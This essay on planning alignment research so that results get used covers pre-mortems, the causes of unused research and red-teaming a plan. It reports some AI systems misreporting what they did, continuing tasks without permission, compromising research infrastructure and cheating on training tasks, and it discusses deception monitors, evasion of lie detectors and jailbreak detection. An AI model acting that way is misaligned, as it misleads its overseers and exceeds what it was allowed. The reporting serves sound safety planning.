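The exercise also relies on intuition, which is only good where you have experience. *Murphyjitsu* gives the example of drivers who slam on the brakes the first time they skid on ice, sure this will stop the car. A researcher who has never worked at an AI company may feel equally sure about what a manager there would do. One remedy is to send the premise to three people, including one who has had that kind of job, and ask each to spend five minutes writing reasons.

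A team that asks a language model for ideas may get generic ones. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) notes that models asked for "AI risks" often fall back on worries such as privacy and bias. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) held ten workshops in which 54 people, in teams with or without AI help, assessed the effects of two AI systems. The help improved assessments of a companion chatbot but made little difference for a system that allocates kidneys for transplant, where specialist knowledge matters more. They recommend that AI offer only hints while people are coming up with ideas, and do more to organise those ideas later.

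A particular company's reasons for refusing a monitor are closer to the kidney case. Newer models may do better, but a model can't list an unwritten rule that nobody has given it. A lone researcher should therefore write a list of reasons first, then use the model to sort them by link and identify links with none.

### Rewriting outside causes as decisions

*Problems with Premortems* gives reason to expect that the list will fill up with other people's faults, such as labs that weren't interested, regulators that were slow, or a field that moved on. *Murphyjitsu* speculates, admittedly without evidence, that people are good at explaining failures because their ancestors needed excuses to give angry chiefs.

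In *It's not my fault*, Goerke, Möller and colleagues (2004) studied how 120 managers thought about their subordinates' performance. When the performance was weak, the managers focused on factors other than themselves when they thought about how it could have gone better, but on what they could do when they thought about how to improve it in future. A pre-mortem also asks people to look back on a failure, though an imaginary one, so it may invite the same excuses. The leader may be able to counter this by following each outside cause with a question about the team's own choices, and by ending the session with a question about what to do next.

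Suppose one reason given for the failure is "The labs were not interested." The leader first asks who at which lab. The answer is the engineer in the second row of the table, who read the paper and decided against spending two weeks on the monitor. The leader then asks which of the team's choices made this likely. The team tested only small models that anyone can download, because they were cheap to run, and the engineer doubted that the results would carry over. Before starting, the team could have asked the engineer what evidence would justify the two weeks. The team rewrites the reason as "We tested only small models, and the engineer wanted to see a result on a large one before trying the monitor. We never asked." It can now decide whether to pay for one large test, perhaps by dropping two of the small ones.

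An explanation like "Regulators move too slowly" can leave out the team's own choices. Suppose the team had planned to contact a standards body when the paper came out in December 2027, but the body had stopped accepting comments on its testing rules that September. The team chose to finish the paper first, and it could have looked up the deadline. A better explanation is "We waited for the finished paper and missed the deadline by three months. A four-page description of the method in August would have been enough." Klein's research team had a similar problem with its company's product review and solved it by changing the schedule.

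The third weak reason is "The technology moved on." By the time the engineer tries the monitor, the company has replaced its model with one of a different design, and the code won't run. The researchers couldn't have prevented that, but they chose to build the monitor around one family of models, and they chose a budget that ran out on the day they published, so nobody had the job of updating the code. They could have asked the engineer how often the company changes its models. The improved reason is "We knew the code would need updating within a year, and we didn't budget for anyone to do it."

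In each case the company or regulator behaves as it did in the original version. The only change is the team's part in the story, which usually suggests something the team could do. Beidas and colleagues worded their themes this way, writing "We recreated the research-to-practice gap" rather than complaining that clinics ignore good evidence.

Some causes are outside the project team's control, such as a company closing its safety team after a bad financial year, and the group shouldn't invent a mistake to explain them. If nobody can name a relevant choice the project team made within a minute or two, the group should mark the cause as outside the team's control but keep it on the list, because it still affects the chance of uptake. If there are many such causes, the team may do better to choose another project.

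### Signs of a poor session

General reasons are the easiest sign to spot. McDermott tells participants to go beyond answers like "budget, time, or management", which would be true of almost any project. The team can test a reason by swapping the monitor for an unrelated project, such as a new benchmark for coding agents. If the reason still fits, as "people didn't know about it" would, it needs a name and a date. The leader can also ask a language model for twenty reasons before the session and hide them until the end. If the team's list is much the same, an hour with five or six people has added little to what a single prompt produced.

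The group should also hear something that at least one of them didn't know. If all six people wrote the same four reasons, either the plan's problems are obvious and somebody should already have fixed them, or the participants are too alike. An invited user with nothing to correct is an especially bad sign, because four researchers are unlikely to have guessed right about every step inside a company. The user is more likely being kind, and may answer more frankly in a private conversation the next day.

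The most serious warning sign is that nobody would change anything after the session. Sometimes that is the right result, for example if a company has already promised an engineer's time and agreed on the test the monitor has to pass. More often, the group has written "communicate better" next to its worst problem and stopped there. In its handout, the weather service advises teams to deal with the two or three most serious concerns first, schedule another meeting for the rest, and review the list every three or four months. If the monitor's developers can't name a test they would add, a person they would call or a date they would move, they should find someone who has turned down a similar tool and ask why, rather than repeat the session with the same people.

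## Why research that works can change nothing

A young research team may never have watched a good result go unused, so its own experience will suggest only some of the reasons. Other projects can supply more. At least seven things can stop a working result from changing anyone's decision, and for each there is a question that might expose the problem before work starts:

| Cause | How it could happen to the monitor | Question to ask beforehand |
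|---|---|---|
| The result doesn't hold on leading models | The team tested small models, and large ones lie differently | What happens to the score as the models get bigger? |
| A simpler method does as well | A second model that just reads the answers catches the same lies | What is the cheapest thing that might work, and has anyone tried it? |
| It costs too much to adopt | Every answer arrives half a second later | Who pays, and how much would they put up with? |
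| Someone else would have done it | A company's own staff finish a similar monitor in the spring | Who else has this idea, and when will they finish? |
| It arrives too late | The company's AI agents can build a monitor in a week | What will the user be able to do without us by the time we finish? |
| It solves a problem that wasn't the bottleneck | The company already knows that its model lies, and sells it anyway | If users had a perfect version tomorrow, what would they do differently? |
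| The user never hears of it or doesn't trust it | The engineer has seen ten lie detectors and believes in none of them | How will this person find out, and what would convince them? |

The leader of a pre-mortem should hide this table until everyone has written down their own reasons. People who see a list first are likely to fill it in instead of thinking about their own plan.

### Results that don't carry over

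Researchers outside AI companies mostly experiment on models they can download, which are usually smaller and older than the ones companies sell. A method may depend on some property of those models that they never noticed. For example, a small model's internal activity might clearly show the true answer just before the model gives a false one. A monitor trained to detect that pattern would miss the lies of a larger model that doesn't produce it.

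Even a company's own tools can stop working on its next model, as Anthropic's alignment tests did once Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise them.

A team without access to a leading model can still measure how its results change with model size. Suppose the monitor catches 98% of planted lies in a small model, 95% in one four times larger, and 88% in the largest one the team can download. The engineer at the company will expect the monitor to do even worse on the company's model, so the team should find out why the catch rate falls before it tries to improve on the 98%.

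### Beaten by a simpler method

The best-documented case is Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into thousands of parts, only a few of which are active at a time. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the method had been the hot topic in its field for a year and a half, but few studies had rigorously compared it with standard alternatives.

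In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team compared methods on the practical task of detecting when a user is asking a model to help with something harmful. The rival method was a linear probe, about the simplest detector there is, which multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a learned weight and adds up the results.

The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful ones included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. Some harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing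 and 1 is perfect.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector using a single feature from the sparse autoencoder couldn't fit its own training prompts. With about 20 features, it did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had expected it to have an advantage. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

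The trouble arose partly because the autoencoder lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity, the probe's score fell by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, about 27 times as much. A team that had tested only familiar prompts would have thought the loss was trivial.

The method did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of its most informative parts responded to question marks, which was informative only because the harmless prompts included questions and the harmful ones were all instructions. A detector could have scored well by checking the punctuation. The researchers cleaned up the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too.

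Smith and colleagues decided to put less work into sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. The team later made this kind of practical test a general rule in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. A sparse autoencoder could therefore do respectably on the usual score, the share of variation explained, while missing nearly all the features it was supposed to find.

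Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks DeepMind's experiment tested the wrong thing. Marks thinks even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not have beaten a linear probe, because nobody had a strong reason to expect a detector that relied on only a few concepts to cope better with new data. Marks expects interpretability to be most useful where nobody has the data to train a probe. For example, Marks and colleagues had worked on a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and had come to rely on gender. They stopped it from using gender without needing any examples that isolated gender from profession. But deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, and Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed.

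One of the DeepMind researchers replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against sparse autoencoders if they can't do it and linear probes can. Marks may well be right about what the experiment shows about sparse autoencoders in general. But the reply settles the question of a route to impact, because a developer who wants to catch harmful requests will use whichever detector works better. Linear probes take little compute, so a team could have made the comparison in its first month.

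### Too expensive to adopt

An attacker can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a lorry by changing the photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training, a well-known defence, finds the small change to each training picture that most increases the classifier's error, then trains the classifier on the altered picture with the correct label. The method became a standard research baseline, so researchers who propose a new defence are expected to compare it with adversarial training.

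By academic standards that is a great success. Yet most image classifiers in real use go without it because of its cost, according to the x-risk sheet by Hendrycks and Mazeika. Much of that cost comes from the search. If the program adjusts each picture seven times, it runs the network about seven extra times for every ordinary training step, so training needs roughly eight times as much computing. The classifier also tends to make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. A company that sorts holiday photographs would have to accept more computing and more mistakes to guard against an attack it has probably never faced.

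Researchers could have learned this by asking a few companies how much accuracy they would give up for a classifier that is harder to fool. If the companies answered "none", reducing the accuracy loss would have been a better project than making the classifier even harder to fool.

Besides adding computing costs, a new method may drive customers away, as OpenAI worried Aaronson's watermark would. For the monitor, suppose a company spends $500 million a year on running its models and the monitor adds 2%. That is $10 million a year, plus pay for the staff who read the flagged answers. A company might pay that, but whoever asks for the money will want a better argument than a good score at detecting planted lies.

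### Someone else was going to do it

More than one group developed inoculation prompting, the technique of requesting bad behaviour during training. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists two papers of that name, one by Tan and colleagues and one by Wichers and colleagues, alongside a third group's closely related method. If either Tan's or Wichers's group had done something else that year, developers would very likely still have had the technique. Each paper added its own experiments, but neither is responsible for the technique's whole effect.

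An outside research team's most likely rivals may be a company's own staff. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers increased their contributions to safety and alignment by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any research area OpenAI tracks. The figure only roughly measures where effort goes, but an outside team that plans to build something OpenAI obviously needs should assume that somebody there has started on it.

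Duplicated work can still be useful. When Smith and colleagues at DeepMind were testing sparse autoencoders, other groups were getting poor results at about the same time using them to build detectors, remove knowledge from models and steer models' behaviour. The DeepMind researchers found their own result disheartening, but they changed direction only because several groups had tried different tasks and mostly failed. So a team that finds a rival at work should ask whether the intended user would act on one result or wants to see two or three. If one is enough, the second team should usually do something else.

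Looking for rivals is easy. The *Shallow Review* lists some of the people working on each research agenda, and a short email to four of them will often reveal what they plan to publish, although people at companies may not be free to answer.

### Overtaken by more capable AI

A result can come too late for the decision the team hoped to inform. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the internet as an example. The designers of many early protocols didn't think about security, and the internet is still less secure than it could have been. Ten years later, anyone with a good idea for securing those protocols faced a much harder job.

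Alignment researchers now also have to consider whether their intended users will soon be able to do the work themselves. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, the company estimates how often its AI agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes gives the figures:

| Time the task would take a person | Completed in March 2026 | Completed in October 2026 |
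|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates depend heavily on the task. Between August and mid-October, they were 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so some of the increase could come from better delegation rather than better agents.

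Some useful work inside OpenAI has already lost part of its audience. Several teams have held office hours where colleagues could get help with broken experiments. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), says that attendance fell during the year and that one team has stopped holding sessions. The advice was presumably as good as ever, but agents are now good at fixing the same problems.

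The monitor's timetable looks worrying beside these figures. The team plans for the engineer to first run the monitor in April 2028. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says that it could also work on alignment. If OpenAI comes close to that target, an engineer there could ask the automated researcher for a lie detector designed around the company's own model, and have it sooner than the four researchers could help install theirs.

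The models the monitor has to work on may also change faster than the team expects. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an assessment in which METR, an outside evaluator, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8). The assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, but if that rate continued, models would change nearly as much during a one-year project as they used to during a two-year one.

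*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, however, suggests that leading agents still struggle with research that has no fixed goal, although the researchers call this tentative and want a larger sample and newer models. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers complain about their agents' judgement and credit people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they also say that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one of them had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

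It is safest to assume that agents will first take over the tasks a researcher can specify completely, such as generating 5,000 planted lies or running the monitor on ten models. Finding out which lies a company is worried about, and persuading it to share some real ones, can't be specified that way. A team that starts in 2027 could let agents do most of the work that can be fully specified, finish by the summer and spend the time it saves working with the company.

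### Solving a problem that wasn't the bottleneck

A bottleneck is whatever currently limits progress, and improving anything else makes little difference until somebody deals with it. For example, DeepMind's linear probe for detecting harmful requests scored 0.999 out of 1 on unfamiliar prompts, which left almost no room for improvement. At least on that task, a lack of accurate detectors wasn't what stopped developers from monitoring for harmful requests. The researchers thought developers could already use such probes to monitor with little compute, but someone would still have to decide to run one.

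The same thing happened with computing when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model. On August 7, 2026, early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI confined work on it to more secure environments. Over the following week, Astra-class models' use of computing fell by another 59.2% in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. About 85% of the freed computing went to other models, so the total hardly changed. The restrictions were meant to improve security, and nothing suggests that they failed at that. But they did little to slow down training overall, because researchers had plenty of other uses for the chips.

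The monitor's developers can check for a bottleneck before they build anything. They could show the company's manager an invented report, with three examples, of 40 answers flagged this week because the model claimed to have run tests that it hadn't. Then they could ask what would happen next. If the manager asks how often the flags are wrong, accuracy matters and the project makes sense. If the manager says that everyone knows about the problem and the next model will probably be better, even a monitor that catches 99% of lies would get the same response. People aren't always good at predicting what they would do, but a vague reply to a specific report is a bad sign.

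### Never heard of, or not believed

Some research probably never reaches its intended users because there is so much of it. Documented cases are hard to find, since people don't write about papers they haven't read. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* organises about 800 links and reports that its authors spent only around two hours on each entry, which is still more time than an engineer with a product to ship has.

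An engineer who does try the monitor may quickly lose faith in it. Suppose the model lies in one answer out of 10,000. In a million answers there are 100 lies, and the monitor catches 95 of them. If it also flags 1% of the honest answers, it raises nearly 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is a real lie. An engineer who reads the first 50 flags will more likely than not find no lies, and may reasonably switch the monitor off. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the general problem alarm fatigue, in which operators start to ignore warnings. The team could have found this out beforehand by asking how many flags somebody would be willing to read each day.

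Users also discount results from people who seemed certain to get them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* comes from researchers who are well known for their position in the debate about AI that improves itself, and they admit that this could influence their work. They therefore recruited collaborators who don't all agree with them and published the disagreements, and they are interested in having "adversarial collaborators" on future evaluations. The monitor's developers could similarly ask an engineer who doubts the monitor to write the lies for its final test, so that a pass would give at least that engineer a reason to believe the result.

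### Tests that stopped a release

In September 2026, alignment tests did change a decision. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company dropped the release because the model had become less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission. It sometimes used outside tools and services even if that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

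OpenAI also left Aaronson's watermark unused, so a general willingness to act on safety research can't be the whole explanation. The tests had a much shorter route to impact. OpenAI was already running them on its own model before release, so nobody had to hear about them, install them or find two spare weeks. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, could publicly present the results as the company's own reasons. Only the last row of the monitor's table still applied, in which an executive holds the model back.

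OpenAI had also committed itself to a standard earlier that month, when it said that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. If nobody has agreed in advance how much deception is too much, a team that wants to launch can dispute any number, but it is harder to dispute the finding that the new model is worse than the old one.

Events helped too. In July, OpenAI had discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused part of its training for two weeks. Zeff describes a summer of reports about misbehaving AI systems across the industry. After that, releasing a model that was known to exceed its instructions would have been embarrassing as well as dangerous. The faults were also bad for business, since few customers want a coding agent that misreports what it has done. The same test results might not have been persuasive in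 a quieter year, or if only safety researchers had cared about the fault.

It isn't clear how much outside researchers contributed, because none of these accounts links the tests to particular projects. The decision may also have gained little time, since by November OpenAI was describing how it had built GPT-6.2 Astra. But the case suggests that a company would more readily adopt the monitor as a pre-release test than as a permanent addition to every answer.

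### Harm is a different outcome

Some alignment research changes decisions for the worse. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire, and want researchers to check that their work improves safety relative to general capabilities. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, a paper by Cundy and Gleave listed in the *Shallow Review*, studies the danger that a model learns to get past a lie detector.

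OpenAI's automated researcher is a larger example. The company hopes it will help solve alignment, but the same system would also speed up work on more capable AI, and OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to complete this process safely.

None of the seven questions will reveal such a danger, because they all look for reasons why nobody would act.

### Hindsight and late success

We can't tell from these cases how common each cause is. We know about the disappointing sparse autoencoder results because a prominent team chose to publish them, which most teams don't do. The causes also overlap. Adversarial training was expensive, but many companies also had no attackers to worry about, so it would be just as fair to say it solved a problem they didn't have. In hindsight, people can choose whichever explanation suits them. To find out how often each cause occurs, somebody would have to follow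 up every project that one funder supported in a given year, including the ones nobody remembers.

Research that has changed nothing so far may still have an effect later. Watermarking went unused at OpenAI for years before a European law gave companies a reason to mark their text. Interest in sparse autoencoders could also recover. Smith and colleagues say they might return to them if researchers fix some of the main faults, and mention a newer design that had already made progress on two of those faults. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also calls further work on more ambitious versions reasonable.

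Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend preparing tools and ideas for a crisis, when people may suddenly want something they had ignored. Such a moment arguably came when OpenAI tightened its standards after the July incident.

A team can't simply rely on this, though, because "someone will need it one day" is an excuse that fits every unused result. If the monitor's developers are counting on a crisis, they should write that down as a link like any other. It depends on someone at the company remembering that the monitor exists and someone having kept the code running until then.

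## Asking outsiders to attack the route

The monitor's developers can answer some of those seven questions themselves, for example by measuring how the score changes with model size. But they can't know from experience how much delay a manager would accept. If all four joined the project because they find lie detection exciting, none is likely to suggest that a cheaper method would do. A red team brings in people who don't share the developers' assumptions, including some who know how the intended users make decisions.

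Four kinds of critic are worth considering:

| Critic | What they can add | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A likely user at an AI company or regulator | How people there really decide, including by rules they don't publish | Politeness, confidentiality, and experience of only one organisation |
| A researcher who doubts the agenda | Simpler rival methods, and reasons why the problem may not matter | An old quarrel with the whole field |
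| A forecaster | A probability for each link, based on how often similar things happen | Precise numbers with little inside knowledge behind them |
| An AI model | A quick, cheap check of the whole plan | Objections that would fit any project |

A team that can find only one critic should choose a likely user of its work, since most rows of the monitor's table depend on users. An official at a regulator, for instance, might point out that the agency can't require a test until a standards body adopts it, which would add a step to the route and perhaps two years.

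A forecaster can help even without inside knowledge. The team and the forecaster separately write down the chance that each row happens if all the earlier rows have. If the team gives the manager's decision 60% and the forecaster gives it 15%, they know which row to discuss. The forecaster may be thinking of ten similar tools that companies tried and dropped. A single number for the whole route, like FutureSearch's, wouldn't show them where they disagree.

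### Real and assigned disagreement

Sceptics are harder to recruit than friends, so a team may want one of its own members to play the sceptic. Psychologists have studied two ways of doing this. A devil's advocate argues against the option the group prefers, and in dialectical inquiry someone also argues for an alternative. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone, while the evidence for dialectical inquiry was weaker.

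Real disagreement seems to work better still. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments on this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, in 1998, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get for pain and suffering. All of them favoured less than $150,000. The messages they saw from the other members were scripted. In some groups, one of these scripted members argued for a much larger sum, apparently out of conviction. In other groups, that member made identical arguments, apparently as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request.

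Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts. Those who had faced a real dissenter had considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in favour of their original position, so the exercise had helped them convince themselves they were right.

The second experiment comes from *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001). Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed objections from a script, and then everyone proposed as many solutions as they could. There were three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group didn't know, one the group knew privately agreed with the majority, and one the group knew believed the objections. The kind of devil's advocate made no difference. People who faced a real dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than people who faced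 any of the three.

The third kind of devil's advocate believed every objection, and everybody knew it, but the benefit disappeared because the experimenter had assigned the role. Nemeth suspects that people respond differently to someone playing a role, partly because they can't persuade that person to change position, and has doubts about red teams for similar reasons. If the monitor's developers invite a sceptic and say "You're our red team, be as harsh as you can", they may lose much of what they wanted from a sceptic. They should instead ask what the person thinks of the plan, including which parts are convincing.

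These experiments counted thoughts and ideas, so they don't show that anyone's decision turned out better. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, found a similar result with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already like, and real disagreement did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did.

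Assigning a devil's advocate may still help when people already disagree. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups of three repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. The groups that became less inclined to persist with a losing choice had both a devil's advocate and members who had started with different preferences. So a team that has found a real sceptic may benefit from also asking a colleague to argue the sceptic's side in the next meeting.

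### The attack and the reply

The exchange takes about three weeks, most of it waiting:

1. The team sends each critic two pages, containing the table of links, the test of uptake, and a note of what the team knows about each user and how it knows.
2. Within a week, the critic picks the weakest link and explains in at most one page why it will fail.
3. Within another week, the team replies in writing. It accepts each objection and says what will change, or rejects it and gives evidence, or admits that it doesn't know and says how it could find out.
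4. The critic answers once, and the exchange ends.

The team should not show outside critics its own pre-mortem list. Critics who see the list will probably comment on it, and the team will lose the chance to learn which reasons for failure only an outsider would think of.

The request to the critic could read:

> Please assume that our monitor works as well as we hope and that other groups have confirmed it. We aren't asking for a review of the method. Which row of the table do you think is least likely to happen? Who would refuse, and what would they do instead? What have you seen that makes you think so? If you expect the plan to work, please say that. What could we find out in the next month that would change your mind?

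Without the second sentence, a researcher will very likely review the method, because researchers usually do that with each other's plans. Separating the method from the route takes some judgement. A critic can reasonably object that planted lies don't resemble real ones, because the route depends on the resemblance, but a critic who would have chosen a different statistical test should save that comment for the paper.

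Writing an objection down makes the critic think it through. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm that has done its research and chosen a stock. Before the firm buys, somebody spends several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, then has to answer questions about it. Nemeth thinks this comes close to real dissent, because the writer has to take seriously the possibility of being wrong. A written objection is also harder to soften than a spoken one, since a kind engineer who sees that the team is disappointed may retreat to "but it could work".

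Suppose a former safety engineer at the company attacks the third row, in which the manager switches the monitor on for every answer. The engineer writes that anything that delays an answer needs the product team's approval, and that in two years the team never approved a delay for a benefit customers couldn't see. The developers reply that they can cut the delay from half a second to a twentieth of a second, but the engineer still expects the product team to refuse.

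More argument won't settle this, so the team needs a rule, and it should agree on the rule before it sends anything out. A reasonable one has three parts:

- If someone can check the disputed point within a month, the team checks it before starting work. Here, it could ask two people who have worked on such product teams.
- If nobody can check it that soon, the critic's view stands on how the critic's own organisation behaves, and the team decides everything else.
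- The team writes the critic's probability next to its own and adds a signpost, which is an observable event, named in advance, that shows whether the link is holding or failing. For example, if nobody at the company has agreed to a trial by January 2028, the engineer was probably right.

Critics shouldn't be able to veto a project, because nearly every route to impact has a step that will probably fail, and critics lose nothing by stopping a good project. The Catholic Church dropped the office of devil's advocate in 1983, but it later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against making her a saint. The Church heard his objection and decided it was irrelevant. A research team may also dismiss an objection after hearing it, provided it writes down why.

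### A public attack on interpretability

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie wrote the best-known attack on a route to impact in alignment, though nobody had assigned him to do it. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, published in August 2023, criticizes a list of 20 routes to impact for interpretability that Neel Nanda had compiled. Interpretability was extremely popular with newcomers at the time. By Segerie's count, it was the subject of 14 of the 16 final projects on one training course that June.

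One of the 20 routes is close to the monitor's. Researchers study parts of a model's inner workings, recognise the parts involved in deception, and so catch a model that is deceiving the people who oversee it. Segerie makes several objections to it, including these:

- The tools were far from good enough. Evan Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deception, and Segerie thought the field had reached the second.
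- There may be nothing to find. A model might behave well simply because someone is watching, without any plan to betray them later, much as a factory robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. This comparison is also Hubinger's.
- Something simpler would probably work first. If DeepMind announced that it had caught a model being deceptive, Segerie wrote, it would far more likely have done so by ordinary prompting. Reading the reasoning that a model writes out also seemed easier than decoding its internal activity.

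The researcher Richard Ngo replied that this was the wrong way to think about new science, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Segerie answered that this argument "proves too much", and it does seem to defend almost any research. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued more modestly that interpretability is mainly a bet on giving researchers new abilities, which they can use to build new alignment techniques. An outsider can at least ask a few years later whether anyone has built such a technique.

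Hubinger gave the best reply to the argument about deception. Segerie had quoted Hubinger on how hard it is to catch deception with interpretability, but Hubinger thinks it is even harder with other methods. A model doesn't have to write down its deception, so reading its written reasoning may reveal nothing. Hubinger accepts Segerie's question of whether a simpler method would work, but answers it differently.

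The evidence since then is mixed. Google DeepMind's linear probes beat its sparse autoencoders, which supports Segerie. But a later comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* cites an OpenAI study of a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on its training tasks. It scored 0% misaligned on OpenAI's main behavioural test, the same as the ordinary version, but a feature inside it that OpenAI associated with a "toxic persona" had become more active, a warning sign that the test missed. Segerie has conceded that some of the post's claims are now incorrect and has become more optimistic about interpretability, but still considers it crucial to red-team a large, established agenda.

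Segerie could not have made the first objection before the work began, because it depends on how far the field had progressed, but the other two needed no results. On the first day of any interpretability project, somebody could have asked which simpler method a company would try first, and the researchers could have planned to run it alongside their own. Segerie also asked DeepMind and OpenAI for a written plan of what they expected their interpretability work to achieve, and a critic can request that on the first day too.

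But objections from first principles are easy to overstate. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that a model could in theory hide deception so well that nobody could tell it from harmless randomness, but argues that this doesn't mean the networks people train will do so. So a critic writing before a project starts will do better to say "a simpler method will match yours" than "this can't work", because an experiment can settle the first claim within weeks.

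*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to this comparison because, when interpretability has to beat simpler methods, the work that survives is whatever beat them, whether or not it produced any understanding. This is a reasonable defence of exploratory research, but it doesn't exempt the monitor, whose developers are promising a company a tool.

The debate was also less productive than it could have been. Ngo complained that the post mixed sensible arguments with unjustified assertions, and another reader thought Ngo had not engaged with its main points. Such problems are hard to avoid when one post attacks nearly 20 routes, which is a good reason to limit a critic to one link and one page. If the two sides had also agreed on a signpost in 2023, they might have chosen "By the end of 2025, interpretability reveals a problem in a widely used model that behavioural tests missed." The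 GPT-4o study and Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would arguably both have counted.

### AI models as critics

A language model can attack a plan in a minute, and the best models now judge research ideas roughly as experts do. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated ideas from 12 fields without knowing which system had produced each one. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. The model agreed less with the experts on soundness, which was also where the experts agreed least with one another.

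Agreeing with experts is only useful if the experts are right, and people are not very good at judging ideas that nobody has tried. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises work by Si and colleagues in which researchers carried out 24 ideas from AI and 19 from people, spending roughly 100 hours on each. Ideas that seemed novel on paper did not always seem novel afterwards, and reviewers judged the finished projects more rigorously because they had results to look at. The scores in *InsightPro* measured qualities such as novelty, importance and soundness, but not whether anybody would use the result.

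Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, tested something closer to a red team. They took six real applications to a British research funder, devised 42 ways of damaging them, such as removing the justification for a cost or making the timetable unrealistically short, and checked whether an AI reviewer flagged the damage. The reviewer did best when it reviewed the proposals a few sections at a time. Its detection rate depended heavily on the kind of flaw, and it mostly missed problems of clarity. Human assessors found its comments largely valid but too focused on compliance and not enough on the proposal as a whole.

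They also tried a "council" of five AI personas, including a Methodological Sceptic and an Impact Champion, which reviewed the proposal separately and then ranked one another's comments. The council used much more computing than a single plain review and did no better. This fits Nemeth's findings about assigned roles, although a model may fail at playing a sceptic for different reasons than a person. To keep the applications confidential, the researchers used a small model on a single machine, so today's leading models would probably catch more.

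The leading models still have weaknesses that matter here. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two met 65% of the standards Epoch sets for its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the empty runs as a key finding about those models.

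Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A model may also judge its own work too leniently, so a team that wrote its theory of change with a model's help should ask a different company's model to criticize it, without mentioning who wrote it.

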